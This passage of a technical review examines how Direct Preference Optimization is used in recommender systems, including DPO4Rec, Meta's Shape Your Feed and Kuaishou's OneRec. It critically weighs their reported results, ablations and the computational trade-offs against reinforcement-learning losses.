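In a week-long test on about 5% of traffic, the full system raised time in the app by 0.40% and 0.34% in two parts of the service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. The full system includes a small set of added weights and a new network structure as well as the DPO term. Removing the DPO term worsened the ranking in offline tests, but removing the added weights worsened it more. The ablations do not include a frozen reference, so they do not directly test the objection to using one. IPA's refreshed reference is a simpler answer to the same objection.

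### DPO4Rec: summaries that help a re-ranker

DPO can also train a language model to supply input to a recommender rather than recommend items itself. *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses Llama 3.1 8B to describe a user's taste in words, including favourite genres and directors. A text encoder turns the description into a vector, which a conventional re-ranker uses as an extra input when ordering candidates.

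DPO4Rec makes a preference pair by sampling ten descriptions of the same user and running the re-ranker with each. The description that leads to the highest NDCG is the preferred output and the one that leads to the lowest is the rejected one, so nobody has to judge whether a description is accurate or well written. The NDCG score depends on ratings the user actually gave, whereas OneRec's reward model predicts how a user would respond. The score can still be noisy, because one user's NDCG changes only when two items swap places, and a small change in the vector may cause a swap by chance.

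The table shows NDCG@5 with PRM, one of three re-rankers in the study. KAR is an earlier method that uses a language model's descriptions without preference training.

| Input to the re-ranker | MovieLens | Amazon books | Amazon beauty products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No descriptions | 0.776 | 0.659 | 0.810 |
| Descriptions from KAR | 0.782 | 0.695 | 0.814 |
| Descriptions from DPO4Rec | 0.785 | 0.702 | 0.835 |

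On films and books, adding descriptions helped more than improving them with DPO. The paper's ablation also shows a large drop in performance when the re-ranker gets no descriptions and a moderate one when the language model gets no DPO training. Beauty products are an exception, but that dataset has only 991 users, about a tenth of whom are in the test set. Sun and colleagues also report better results than with descriptions from the much larger GPT-4o, but that comparison is doubtful because the GPT-4o results for two different re-rankers are identical to five decimal places on both films and books.

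Performance peaked in the second round of the procedure and fell in the third, which Sun and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Their β of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, lets the policy move far from the reference model. Each preferred description also wins its only comparison, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that β does little to prevent overfitting in that situation.

### Shape Your Feed: repeated DPO on user feedback

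*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lets people say what they want in their feed, for example "more cooking" or "less clickbait". One language model keeps a written profile of each user's wishes. Another, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, scores how well each candidate post matches the profile, and the system removes posts with low scores and reorders the rest.

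Meta first fine-tunes the scoring model on labels from a group of larger language models, which vote on whether a post matches a profile. On a benchmark, these larger models agreed with people 96% of the time. Meta then trains the scoring model with DPO on pairs derived from user actions, such as tapping "Show Less" or dismissing a post, and uses the larger models' judgments where users gave no response. It repeats the DPO stage as new feedback arrives. The system needs no separately trained reward model and generates no recommendations during training, so it is closer to the simplicity of the original DPO method than OneRec is.

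| Scoring model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with a few examples in the prompt | 83.8% | 47.1% | 60.2% |
| After SFT | 98.2% | 78.2% | 74.9% |
| After SFT and DPO | 98.9% | 79.2% | 79.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brought most of the improvement. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the SFT figures imply that only about 4% of the posts match the profile, so a model that always answered "no match" would be right about 96% of the time. Recall, the share of matching posts that the model recognizes, is more informative, and DPO raised it by 4.5 points with no loss of precision.

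Xu and colleagues also kept all explicit user feedback out of SFT and used it only for DPO. The gain may therefore come from the feedback, and further SFT on the same feedback might have achieved as much. The test labels came from judges that had also helped to label the training data. On a separate set of 1,029 examples labelled by people, the final model had a recall of 74.7%, but the paper gives no result there for SFT alone. That set would have been too small to compare the two reliably, because its results imply only 87 matching posts, which gives recall a standard error of almost 5 points.

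In a live test lasting several months, the whole system reduced dismissals of posts by 1.7% and dislikes by 2.7%. No test group used the system without DPO.

### What is left of DPO's advantage

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues introduced it, needs no reward model, critic or text generation during training. OneRec's version needs both a reward model and generation. It still doesn't need a critic, but GRPO and ECPO don't need one either. In Kuaishou's setup, both approaches sampled 1% of the data or users and scored the results with a reward model, so DPO no longer had an obvious advantage in computation.

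DPO also uses less of what the reward model provides. ECPO uses all four scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, while IPA would keep only the best and worst videos and ignore the size of the gap between them. That discards useful information if the scores are reliable, but ignoring their size may be safer if only their order can be trusted. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

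One lasting advantage of DPO is that it does not depend on how the outputs were produced. OneRec-V2's reinforcement learning needs the probability with which a video was originally generated, which does not exist for videos from the old multi-stage system. For those videos, OneRec-V2 substitutes the current policy's probability, which fixes the ratio of current to original probability at 1. DPO uses the reference policy's probability instead, which can be computed for any video with a semantic ID. DPO's σ weight also shrinks a pair's gradient once the policy has learned that pair, so DPO already limits updates in a way similar to the limit GBPO adds for disliked videos.

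Preparing the pairs separately from training also leaves time for slow scoring methods. DPO4Rec can run its re-ranker ten times per user, and Meta can wait for several large models to vote, without delaying training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, which gives up this advantage to get fresh data. It generates new outputs at every step, scores them with a reward model and trains on the best and worst. IPA is similar, except that it replaces its generator once per round.

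Kuaishou's published tests do not show whether replacing the DPO loss with a reinforcement learning loss was worthwhile, because none of them compares the two. The February paper compares DPO with other preference losses and with no preference training, and the June report compares models trained with and without reinforcement learning. A direct test would give both methods the same reward model, the same generated videos and equal shares of live traffic.
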